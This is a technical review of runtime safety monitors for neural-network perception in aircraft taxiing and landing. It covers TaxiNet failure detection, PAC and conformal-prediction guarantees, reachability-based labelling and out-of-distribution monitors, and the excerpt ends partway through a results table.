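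Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day as the monitor's inputs, and perhaps leaving out the camera images and TaxiNet's own estimates. Such a monitor doesn't rely on the component it is supposed to check. Other researchers use the images and label each one by whether it would lead the aircraft off the runway.

The finished monitor is the decision module in a Simplex architecture. When it raises an alarm, a safe controller takes over the aircraft. In the experiment, this controller was a simple program that imitated a human pilot.

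### Shadows and skid marks

Torfah and colleagues first gave the learning algorithm only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft left the runway in most simulations. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. The algorithm had found the same conditions that Fremont and colleagues identified by hand. Shadow was not among its inputs, but the time and cloud cover were enough to predict whether there would be one.

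Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet from its start. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centreline there, and TaxiNet's estimates were wrong. The monitor could not have learned this, even from more simulations of the same kind, because its inputs stay the same throughout a run and so are identical just before the skid marks and on clean tarmac.

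The researchers therefore added information about skid marks and lengthened the segments from one step to ten. The new monitor raised an alarm after the aircraft had driven over skid marks for ten steps. The safe controller steered the aircraft back to the centreline, and TaxiNet resumed control once the marks ended.

A monitor can detect only what shows up in its inputs, and here people had to notice the failures and work out which input was missing. It is easy to choose the wrong inputs. Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark in their tests but removed it because its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. Torfah and colleagues explain that small patches cause at most brief errors from which the aircraft recovers, whereas a long stretch can lead it off the runway. An engineer who relied on the earlier test would have left out an input the monitor needed.

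The new input is also easier to get in simulation, where the position of every skid mark is known. A real aircraft would need a recent survey of the runway or a second vision system, which could make errors of its own.

The experiment shows that the method can find real causes of failure. The reliability of the monitors remains unclear because Torfah and colleagues describe typical runs and report no rates of misses or false alarms.

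### Retraining the network instead

Engineers can also use the failures to improve the network. Fremont and colleagues trained a new version on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions in their Scenic program. The share of runs that met the 1.5 m specification rose from 55% to 82%, and the share that left the runway fell from 9.1% to 3.9%. Spreading the training scenes more evenly over the conditions cut the share that left the runway to 0.6%, and the afternoon failures disappeared.

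The runway intersection was harder to fix. A version trained on extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway had a success rate of 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs. But it still typically strayed by several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. When the team instead trained the 82% version further with added intersection images, its success rate fell to 73%.

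Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype. Retraining therefore reduces the need for a monitor but doesn't eliminate it. Retraining can also make an existing monitor obsolete, since a monitor fitted to the original TaxiNet would keep raising alarms on clear afternoons, which the retrained network can handle.

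### Why the monitor is only approximately right

Exact learning algorithms look for the simplest rule that agrees with every training example. Torfah and colleagues decided against them for two reasons. Many efficient exact algorithms need noise-free data, but the simulator doesn't always produce the same result from the same input. Resolving every conflict in favour of "unsafe" would also make the monitor very conservative.

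The other reason is the number of possible inputs. Suppose the monitor distinguishes 16 times of day, 6 types of cloud, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and whether there are skid marks. That gives 16 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 6,144 possible inputs at each step, already a serious challenge for the best exact algorithms. Even if only the skid-mark reading changes within a segment, there are 3,072 × 2¹⁰, or about 3.1 million, possible ten-step segments.

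Approximate algorithms allow some disagreement with the data and minimise a measure of error, such as the share of segments that the monitor gets wrong. They often come with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the monitor's error rate is at most ε, or at most ε above that of the best monitor of the same type. Here δ is the chance that the training runs were unrepresentative.

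A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what 500 simulations can establish. If engineers test a finished monitor on n new, independent runs, then with probability 1 − δ its measured error rate differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 6 percentage points. Learning needs more data than testing because the algorithm chooses among many candidates, and one of them may fit the training runs by luck. If it chooses among a million trees, replacing 2/δ with 2,000,000/δ makes the bound hold for all of them at once, and the margin grows to about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 87,500 runs.

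PAC guarantees also concern the average error, which can be low even when the monitor fails in the cases that matter most. With the best retrained version of TaxiNet, the aircraft left the runway in 0.5% of runs. A monitor for this event that never raised an alarm would miss every case but be wrong in only 0.5% of runs.

### The gap between simulation and operation

Torfah and colleagues describe the PAC guarantee as covering most of the traces observed in operation. This is true only if conditions occur as often in operation as in the simulation, because the proof assumes that training and later use draw from the same distribution. The Scenic program defines that distribution here, with rain a third of the time and every hour of daylight equally common, and no airport has exactly this mix.

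A monitor's error rate can be much higher at an airport than in simulation. Suppose a monitor is wrong about 1% of simulated segments, all of them in heavy cloud at dawn, and these conditions make up 2% of the simulation. The monitor is then wrong half the time in those conditions. At an airport where they make up 20% of operations, its error rate would be 10%.

Engineers could correct for a different mix of weather if they knew it, but they can't correct in the same way for conditions the simulator doesn't reproduce. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain when the rain setting was below about 25%, so their program never used a lower setting. The monitor's training data therefore contained no light rain, and the guarantee does not cover it.

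Installing the monitor may also change the distribution. If TaxiNet drives alone in the training runs, they don't cover what happens when it regains control from a pilot in the middle of the runway. VerifAI can address this problem by simulating the system together with its monitor and searching for cases where the monitor fails, but this still relies on the simulator.

### Accepting false alarms

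Torfah and colleagues allow a monitor both to raise false alarms and to miss problems, but they count misses as worse. When full correctness isn't possible, verification researchers often build a monitor that never misses and accept any number of false alarms. Torfah and colleagues reject this because people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms. For TaxiNet, they adjusted the weights in the learning algorithm, and the resulting monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer situations in which the aircraft left the runway.

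The right weights depend on the fallback. A false alarm does little harm if it briefly hands control to an attentive pilot, but it creates a new danger if it stops the aircraft on an active runway.

### Choosing which simulations to run

The TaxiNet monitors came from passive learning, in which the algorithm receives a fixed set of runs. Engineers can add more failures to that set if failures are rare. In active learning, the algorithm selects what to simulate next, so it usually needs less data, but its statistical guarantees are weaker. Active learning is also harder to set up because the algorithm may need a particular sequence of observations, and engineers have to find a simulation that produces it. This is feasible when only the starting conditions vary, or when engineers can use the observations themselves, such as a car's throttle and steering, to control the simulation.

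Torfah and colleagues also proposed an intermediate approach, in which VerifAI would search for a candidate monitor's misses and false alarms in a counterexample loop like the one used to mine assumptions. In 2022 the Berkeley group built such a framework for monitors that predict when a system is about to leave its ODD, and applied it to a simulated car.

A year later the group turned to δ, the chance that a single round of training produces a bad monitor. It combined several trained monitors into an ensemble and proved a bound on the ensemble's estimated risk of misclassification. The bound falls exponentially with the number of monitors and is proportional to the risk of each one. For example, if each of five monitors independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that at least three are bad is about 0.12%. Ensembles don't help with a missing input, however, because five monitors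 without information about skid marks would all miss the same failures.

### Forecasting the distance from the centreline

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained neural networks to forecast how far the aircraft will be from the centreline over the next three seconds. The inputs are the conditions of the run, the vision network's recent estimates and the aircraft's recent true deviations, which satellite positioning could supply. Each forecast is a probability distribution, whereas a decision tree gives a yes-or-no answer. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen quantile of the forecast reaches the safety limit. A high quantile makes the monitor cautious, because at the 0.995 quantile it raises an alarm even if the forecast chance of exceeding the limit is only 0.5%.

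The researchers could not get access to TaxiNet and used TinyTaxiNet, a smaller open-source network. They simulated 1,996 scenarios in X-Plane, with limits of 5 m for distance and 5 degrees for heading. The best of four forecasting networks, a type called a temporal fusion transformer, gave these average results:

| Limit | Quantile | Violations missed | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
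| Distance, 5 m | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Distance, 5 m | 0.995 | under 0.1% | 7.6% |
| Heading, 5 degrees | 0.5 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| Heading, 5 degrees | 0.995 | 6.8% | 69.2% |

These figures quantify the trade-off Torfah and colleagues described. For heading, a monitor can catch 93% of violations, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are then false.

The results for distance probably make the forecasters look better than they are. In many runs, the system mistook a line more than 5 m from the centreline for the real one and kept following it. After that, it is easy to predict another violation in the next three seconds. The forecasters were also trained on the earlier parts of the runs and tested on the final parts of the same runs, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in new conditions.

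### Estimating risk from uncertain observations

Sometimes the same sensor readings fit both a safe and a dangerous situation. In an example inspired by another of Boeing's problems for the DARPA programme, an aircraft approaches a runway while vehicles move on the ground, and its cameras report their positions imperfectly. Suppose the readings imply an 80% chance that a vehicle is waiting, in which case the risk of collision is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is entering the runway, in which case the risk is 60%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 12.8%. A monitor that considered only the more likely situation would estimate the risk at 1%.

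In the talk *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Torfah (2025) defines the monitor's task as raising an alarm when the risk, weighted by the probability of each course of events and of the readings it would produce, exceeds a threshold. In *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, Junges, Seshia and Torfah (2025) apply active learning to this task. They model the uncertainty with Markov decision processes, which combine random events with choices whose probabilities are unknown. They report initial results in which the method learned accurate monitors for a set of autonomous systems.

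These calculations require probabilities. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, estimate them from simulations and track the uncertainty in their estimates. They use a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. Each transition has an interval of possible probabilities instead of a single value, and the interval narrows as data accumulate. With one plausible choice of settings, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.73 for a transition seen once in 5 visits to a state, and from 0.198 to 0.208 for one seen 200 times in 1,000 visits.

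The monitor computes the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals allow. This makes its estimates cautious for states that the simulations rarely reached, where a single probability estimated from a few visits could be badly wrong. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that has the true probabilities but receives the same imperfect readings. To save data, the learner runs extra simulations where the risk is still most uncertain.

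Skurka and colleagues tested the method on models of the landing problem, of two robots avoiding each other, and of the board game snakes and ladders. In one of the robot models, monitors with single-valued probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test cases, while the interval monitors almost always overestimated it. The interval monitors were also more accurate than monitors fitted directly to observations without a model. But on the larger landing models, every method that finished was far from the ideal monitor, and computation for the largest model exceeded a 12-hour time limit.

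The theory guarantees that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as long as the engineers have listed the system's states correctly. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables that define the states, the guarantee no longer applied, and the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk in the board game. This is another case of the skid-mark problem, here in the choice of the model's states.

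### Choosing among several controllers

A system can respond to an alarm by switching to a safer controller before resorting to the fallback. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, gave a simulated car 15 neural-network controllers, each trained in different conditions. Their monitor estimates how likely each controller is to fail given the weather, the time, the type of road and the distance to other road users. It picks the safest controller, and uses the fallback only if even that one is too risky. The monitor is trained by active learning, which tests the controllers and conditions for which its predictions are least certain.

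When the controllers' training together covered all the test conditions, averaging their outputs failed in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the runs with pedestrians and other traffic. The monitor did considerably better, but even with a 30% rate of unnecessary switches to the fallback, it succeeded in only about 80% of the lane-keeping runs and 70% of the runs with traffic. When the tests covered the full range of conditions, including many that none of the controllers had trained for, every method without the fallback failed in more than half of the runs, because the monitor often had no good controller to choose.

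## A failure detector trained on images that lead the aircraft off the runway

Torfah and colleagues' first monitor could not predict the failures on skid marks because skid marks were not among its inputs. A monitor that takes the camera images as input has less of this problem, since it receives everything the vision network receives. To train one, engineers need many images labelled by whether the aircraft will leave the runway if TaxiNet keeps steering. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) computes these labels by working backwards from failure. It extends an earlier detector from *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023).

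### Working backwards from the runway edge

The model describes the aircraft by its distance p from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. Its speed is a constant 5 m/s. At Grant County International Airport, a run fails when the aircraft is 10 m or more from the centreline. The margin in state x is therefore

l(x) = 10 − |p|,

which is zero or negative only in the failure states. The value function V gives the smallest margin between time t and the end of the run at time T, if the aircraft is in state x at time t and TaxiNet steers throughout:

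V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)), for τ from t to T.

V is 3 if the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline is 7 m, and −2 if it is 12 m. A run enters the failure set if and only if its smallest margin is zero or less, so the states with V ≤ 0 are those from which TaxiNet will steer the aircraft off the runway before time T. Control engineers call these states the backward reachable tube of the failure set, shortened here to "unsafe set".

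Nobody has to simulate a whole run to find V. At time T no time remains, so V(x, T) = l(x). For earlier times, the calculation goes backwards in small steps:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) },

where x′ is the state that follows x under TaxiNet's steering. In continuous time this becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f, l − V } = 0,

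where f is the rate at which the state changes. The first term is zero while the smallest margin still lies ahead, because V then stays constant along the run. The second is zero when the current margin is the smallest.

The calculation needs one steering command for each state, because the next state depends on the command. The command depends on the camera image, and no formula gives the image seen from a given state. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore used the X-Plane simulator to render one image for each point of a grid with 101 values per dimension, about a million states, and recorded TaxiNet's command for each image.

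The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes it hard to add variables such as cloud cover. The 2024 paper replaces the grid with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate V. The network's inputs are the state, the time remaining, the time of day and the cloud cover. Training penalises the network wherever its output violates the equation or differs from l at time T, so it needs no examples of correct values. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one network for each of five runways, with a horizon of 10 seconds.

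The calculation took about 15 hours with roughly a million samples, mostly spent rendering images and running TaxiNet on them. The researchers estimate that the same analysis on a grid would take about 19 hours. Simulating a run from each of a million states, at 6 seconds per run, would take about 70 days.

The method also finds failures that random testing usually misses. In the morning, from some positions at Grant County, TaxiNet followed a painted side strip instead of the centreline and left the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to see this failure once. The aircraft taxied correctly when they covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch in the images, and also at night, when the strip was too dark to see.

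Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that a TaxiNet controller keeps the aircraft on this runway from a large set of starting states. The proof did not rule out this failure because it covered only images that a generative network could produce, and that network had learned from a 200 m stretch starting about 300 m down the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal searched between 100 and 250 m, before that stretch begins.

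DeepReach has no such proof. Chakraborty and colleagues give no bound on the error in V, and even a small error can change a label where V is close to zero.

### Labelling images by their consequences

To build the training set, the researchers drew random states, rendered an image for each and labelled the image unsafe if V ≤ 0. The set contained 240,000 images from three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They used it to fine-tune EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier. The fine-tuned classifier returned a number between 0 and 1 for each image, with higher numbers meaning "unsafe".

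These labels don't always match the size of TaxiNet's estimation errors. In one simulated run, TaxiNet's initial estimate was badly wrong, but the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway. In another, the initial error was small, but the aircraft ended up off the runway. A detector trained to recognise large estimation errors would raise a false alarm in the first run and miss the failure in the second. Adjusting the error threshold changed the states in which these mistakes occurred but did not eliminate them.

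Disagreement among several networks was no better as a warning sign. The team trained five versions of TaxiNet from different initial weights and treated an image as unsafe if their estimates varied too much. In some states that led off the runway, all five gave similar wrong estimates. In some safe states near the middle of the runway, their estimates disagreed. A third method, which measures how unusual an input is for the trained network, did better but still missed many unsafe states on one side of the runway.

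The comparison is only qualitative, because the papers map the states that each method labels unsafe but give no recall or false-alarm rates for the alternatives. The maps also treat the computed unsafe set as the truth. Still, the maps support the narrower point that estimation errors and disagreement are unreliable substitutes for system-level labels.

### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags, and accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly. The researchers tested the detector in the evening, a time of day absent from its training, and on two new runways. They compared the usual threshold of 0.5 with a calibrated threshold of 0.019, which they chose to reach 99.5% recall. These are the results under clear skies:

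| Runway | In training? | Recall, usual threshold | Accuracy, usual threshold | Recall, calibrated | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

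The detector recognised most unsafe images even on new runways, but it raised far too many false alarms at San Francisco. With the calibrated threshold, it missed almost no unsafe images there but misclassified 27.7% of all images, so more than a quarter must have caused false alarms. The 2023 detector missed more unsafe images at San Francisco but made fewer errors overall, with about 90% recall and 90% accuracy.

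Many of the remaining errors occurred near the boundary of the unsafe set, where two almost identical images can have different labels. A run that starts in a safe state crosses this boundary 10 seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway, so the detector may raise the alarm late. The detector also did badly on a test runway whose yellow lines misled TaxiNet. The lines were visible in the camera image it received, but it had not been trained on any runway with yellow lines.

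### Slowing the aircraft

Each time the detector flags an image, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. TaxiNet resumes normal control when an image looks safe again. In a test at Grant County, the detector and fallback reduced the share of states that end in failure from 25.75% to 14.83%, a relative drop of 42%. With the 2023 detector, the share fell only to 18.24%.

The fallback brakes gently. The complete system processes 25 images per second, so continuous alarms slow the aircraft by 0.25 m/s every second. It then needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop, and if it is heading for a nearby edge, it will leave the runway first. Chakraborty and Bansal calculated that from some states close to the edge, the aircraft would have left the runway even with perfect position estimates. The detector's labels don't indicate whether the aircraft is still in the fallback's recovery region.

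The model may also make slowing down look more useful than it is, because the aircraft can turn at the same rate at any speed and so turns more tightly when it is slower. In the model that Katz and colleagues used, the turning rate is proportional to speed, as it is for any vehicle with a steered wheel. In that model, an aircraft that slows down but keeps the same steering angle at each point follows the same path, so it stays on the runway only if it stops in time.

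Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that steers by a noisy satellite position, and it significantly reduced the unsafe set. The fallback needs a second source of position data that works when the camera-based estimates fail.

### A guarantee on recall

The calibrated threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's scores on known examples to bound how often it will be wrong on new ones. Chakraborty and colleagues want a bound on missed unsafe images, so they use a class-conditional version that calibrates on unsafe images only:

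1. Take n unsafe images that played no part in training.
2. Give each image the score s = 1 − σ, where σ is the detector's output. A high score means that the detector wrongly considers the image safe.
3. Choose the permitted miss rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score.
4. In operation, flag every image with a score of at most q, or equivalently with σ ≥ 1 − q.

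The proof assumes that a new unsafe image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning all orderings of the n + 1 images are equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The detector flags the image if its rank is k or lower, which has probability at least k/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α.

Suppose there are 99 unsafe calibration images and α is 0.05. Then k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest score becomes the threshold. If that score is 0.90, the detector flags every image for which its output is 0.10 or more. It has at least a 95% chance of flagging a new unsafe image.

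This figure is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. If the images are independent, about 2.5% of calibration sets of this size would give a detector a true recall below 90%. This would happen much less often with a larger set, and Chakraborty and colleagues used 40,000 images. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits the probability of a bad calibration set to a chosen level, assuming that the scores are independent and come from a single distribution.

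The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would satisfy it. At 25 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would cause a false alarm every four seconds on average. "Unsafe" also means unsafe according to the neural approximation of V, so any errors in the labels carry over to the guarantee.

The 95% recall is for individual images, and the share of dangerous runs the detector catches may be different. Consecutive images look alike, so a marking that makes the detector miss one image will probably make it miss the next. In the worst case, all the misses fall in the same few runs, and the detector never raises an alarm in them.

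A guarantee for whole runs requires one score per run. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) computes such a score for predictions of how other vehicles and pedestrians will move by taking the largest scaled error over all time steps and road users. For the aircraft, engineers could take the detector's highest output in each failing run up to the last moment when the fallback can still help. Calibrating on 99 such runs would give at least a 95% chance of a timely alarm in a new failing run from the same distribution.

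### When conditions change

In untested conditions, new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the guarantee no longer holds when the monitor is needed most. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't carry over to the evening tests or the new runways. Recall stayed high, but only three of the six results on familiar runways (counting clear and overcast skies separately) reached the intended 99.5%. The paper's text says all six did.

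The proposed remedy is to add labelled images from the new conditions to the calibration set. This raised average recall over all runways from 99.2% to 99.5% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 87.3%. Recall was still below 99.5% in four of the ten results. Labelling the images also requires a simulation of the new conditions, so the remedy works for a planned move to another airport but not for unexpected conditions on the runway.

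Exchangeability can fail even at a familiar airport, because the calibration images come from randomly drawn states, while a taxiing aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that updating the control policy can also change the distribution of future scores, which may invalidate the guarantee.

A weaker guarantee still holds if engineers can bound the change in advance. One measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most ρ, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α − ρ, instead of 1 − α. For the detector, ρ has to bound the change in the distribution of scores for unsafe images.

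With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.03, the guaranteed recall is 92%. Engineers can restore 95% by calibrating with α = 0.02, which sets the threshold at the 98th smallest of the 99 scores. If ρ is 0.05 or more, they can guarantee 95% only by flagging every image. For a target of 99.5%, ρ must be below 0.005 to avoid this. If one in ten unsafe images at a new airport shows yellow lines and the rest resemble the calibration images, ρ could be as high as 0.10, and the guaranteed recall of a detector calibrated for 95% would fall to 85%.

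Another kind of bound suits conditions that affect all images slightly. If a change in lighting raises the score of each unsafe image by at most r, adding r to the threshold preserves the guarantee. In the earlier example, r = 0.05 moves the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, and the detector flags every image with an output of at least 0.05. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor based on the same principle. The monitor widens the range of predicted trajectories to allow for a bounded change and triggers a safety override if any trajectory in the range would violate the specification.

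Rahaman and colleagues point out that r cannot be known without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar known conditions. In their simulation, a vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. It briefly measured the obstacles' sideways speed, and a generative model then produced calibration scores for that speed. The predictions met the 90% target in all ten test conditions when corrected for r. The vehicle frequently violated its safety limits when it used a fixed calibration set and did not update its plan along the way. Five of the conditions were new to the generative model, but four of these lay between conditions it had trained on.

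This approach could work for the time of day or the cloud cover, which an aircraft can measure and engineers can simulate, but it doesn't help with a kind of marking that nobody thought to include. The bound is an environment assumption, and the detector cannot check it during operation because it has no labels showing which new images are unsafe.

Methods that need less advance knowledge give weaker guarantees. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the classifier's guesses as labels. Their guarantee still depends on a bound on how far the images of each class have shifted. Other methods assume no such bound and adjust the permitted miss rate as errors come in. According to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025),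 their guarantees generally hold only in the long run or in a relaxed form. These methods suit a taxiing aircraft poorly, because the system would discover a missed alarm only when the aircraft left the runway.

### Shadows and the choice of network

Chakraborty and colleagues found that the aircraft's evening shadow did little to worsen TaxiNet's performance, and that the unsafe sets for morning and evening were similar. But in the 2021 study by Torfah and colleagues, the shadow caused TaxiNet to leave the runway in most simulations on clear afternoons.

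The two groups tested different networks, both called TaxiNet. The 2021 study built on the work of Fremont and colleagues, who had received their network from Boeing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a TaxiNet with 24 layers, five of them convolutional. Chakraborty and colleagues instead refer readers to Katz and colleagues for the details of their network. That network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from a colour image of 200 by 360, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). Chakraborty and colleagues say clouds don't affect the network because the reduction averages pixels. The averaging may also weaken the effect of shadows, though they didn't test this.

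The studies also differed in time of day and in what counted as a failure, so the choice of network may not explain the whole difference. But Fremont and colleagues had already removed the afternoon failures by training their network on other images, which shows that how much harm a shadow does depends on the network.

A detector trained on one network's failures is therefore specific to that network. One built for the network that Chakraborty and colleagues tested could miss failures in Boeing's version. Retraining a network can also introduce failures that were not in the old detector's training data. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on images from its unsafe set, the set shrank by 20% overall, but at Atlanta the new version failed from some states that the old one had handled.

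After each update to the network, engineers have to recompute the unsafe set, relabel the images, and retrain and recalibrate the detector. They can reuse the rendered images because the camera's view from a given state doesn't depend on the network.

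## Detecting unfamiliar images during vision-based landing

The taxiing detector learned from images that a calculation had labelled as leading off the runway. But engineers often have no such examples of failure, only the images they used to train the network. A monitor fitted to those images can learn what is normal and raise an alarm at anything else. Dario and colleagues tested such monitors on a landing task and measured how many of the network's errors the monitors caught.

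### Finding the runway

In vision-based landing, a computer works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. The study covers the first step, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway. The network is a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector.

The ODD requires a fully visible runway with its usual markings, clear daylight without fog or rain, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from about 150 m to 5.6 km before the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side. It also limits the angle of descent and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

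The images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. Dario and colleagues kept the 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images that were inside the cone. They split these by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some from outside the cone.

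The researchers measure the intersection over union of each predicted box and the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They count a box as correct if this value is at least 0.7, whereas the usual minimum is 0.5. If two equal boxes are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, the value is 80/120 = 0.67, which counts as an error. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway. These are component errors, and the study doesn't simulate whether the aircraft would land safely.

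### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they examine:

- **ODD monitors** check the stated operating conditions, often with other sensors. The one in the study compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the cone.
- **OOD monitors** compare an image with the training images before the network processes it. This one measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of the four is more extreme than in almost all training images.
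- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for signs of error in the network's internal activations or its output. The study uses boxes around activations.

Most methods published as OOD detectors belong in this scheme's third group because they use the network's activations or outputs. Dario and colleagues put these methods in their own group because an unusual activation can come from an unusual image or from an error the network makes on an ordinary one.

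The line between the first two groups depends on the available sensors. Fog is outside the ODD, but the dataset has no weather records, so the ODD monitor can't check for it and only the image-based monitors can respond to it.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

A classifier computes a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

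pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the largest pₖ is below a threshold. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same top score (0.94) as logits of 0, −3 and −4, even though the second set is much weaker evidence for every class. The energy-based method instead uses log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is about 4.07 for the first set and 0.07 for the second.

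The Mahalanobis method uses the activations h(x) of an inner layer. For each class c, engineers compute the mean μ_c of the training activations, and they estimate a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the activations vary around these means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, adjusted for that variation:

M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

A high score triggers an alarm. If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 1 in the first adds 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 4. Like other feature-distance methods, this one can use only the distinctions the network has learned.

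Reconstruction error doesn't use the monitored network at all. Engineers train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the training images with a function C and restore them with a function D. The score is

E(x) = ‖x − D(C(x))‖²,

the squared difference between the image and its restored version. The autoencoder has practised only on familiar images, so it should restore unfamiliar ones badly. But an image of dense fog contains little detail to lose, and its error may be smaller than that of a clear view. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore accept an image that the monitored network can't handle.

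### Boxes around activations

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a chosen layer while the network processes the training images. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value is outside its limits, which takes only two comparisons per neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and four training images produce the activations (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 2.2), (1.6, 3.0) and (2.0, 2.6). The box runs from 1.0 to 2.0 for the first neuron and from 2.0 to 3.0 for the second.

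- **A detection:** A noisy image produces (2.6, 2.4), and the network puts the runway in the wrong place. The first value is above 2.0, so the monitor raises an alarm.
- **A miss:** The network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, with activations of (1.1, 2.9). Both values are within their limits, so there is no alarm, even though no training image combined a low first value with a high second one.

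Engineers can reduce such misses by grouping similar activations and drawing a box around each group. With one box around the first two training images and another around the last two, (1.1, 2.9) falls outside both and triggers an alarm. But a harmless image at (1.4, 2.4), which the single box accepted, now triggers an alarm too.

The boxes also depend on which training images engineers include. If the network misclassified a fifth training image with activations of (3.0, 1.0), including it would stretch the single box to four times its area, and the monitor would accept the noisy image. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share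 of alarms that were justified. Dario and colleagues followed this advice in the landing study.

### Results on ordinary images

The landing study scores each monitor with three numbers. Safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected. The last column below follows from the first and third numbers:

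| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
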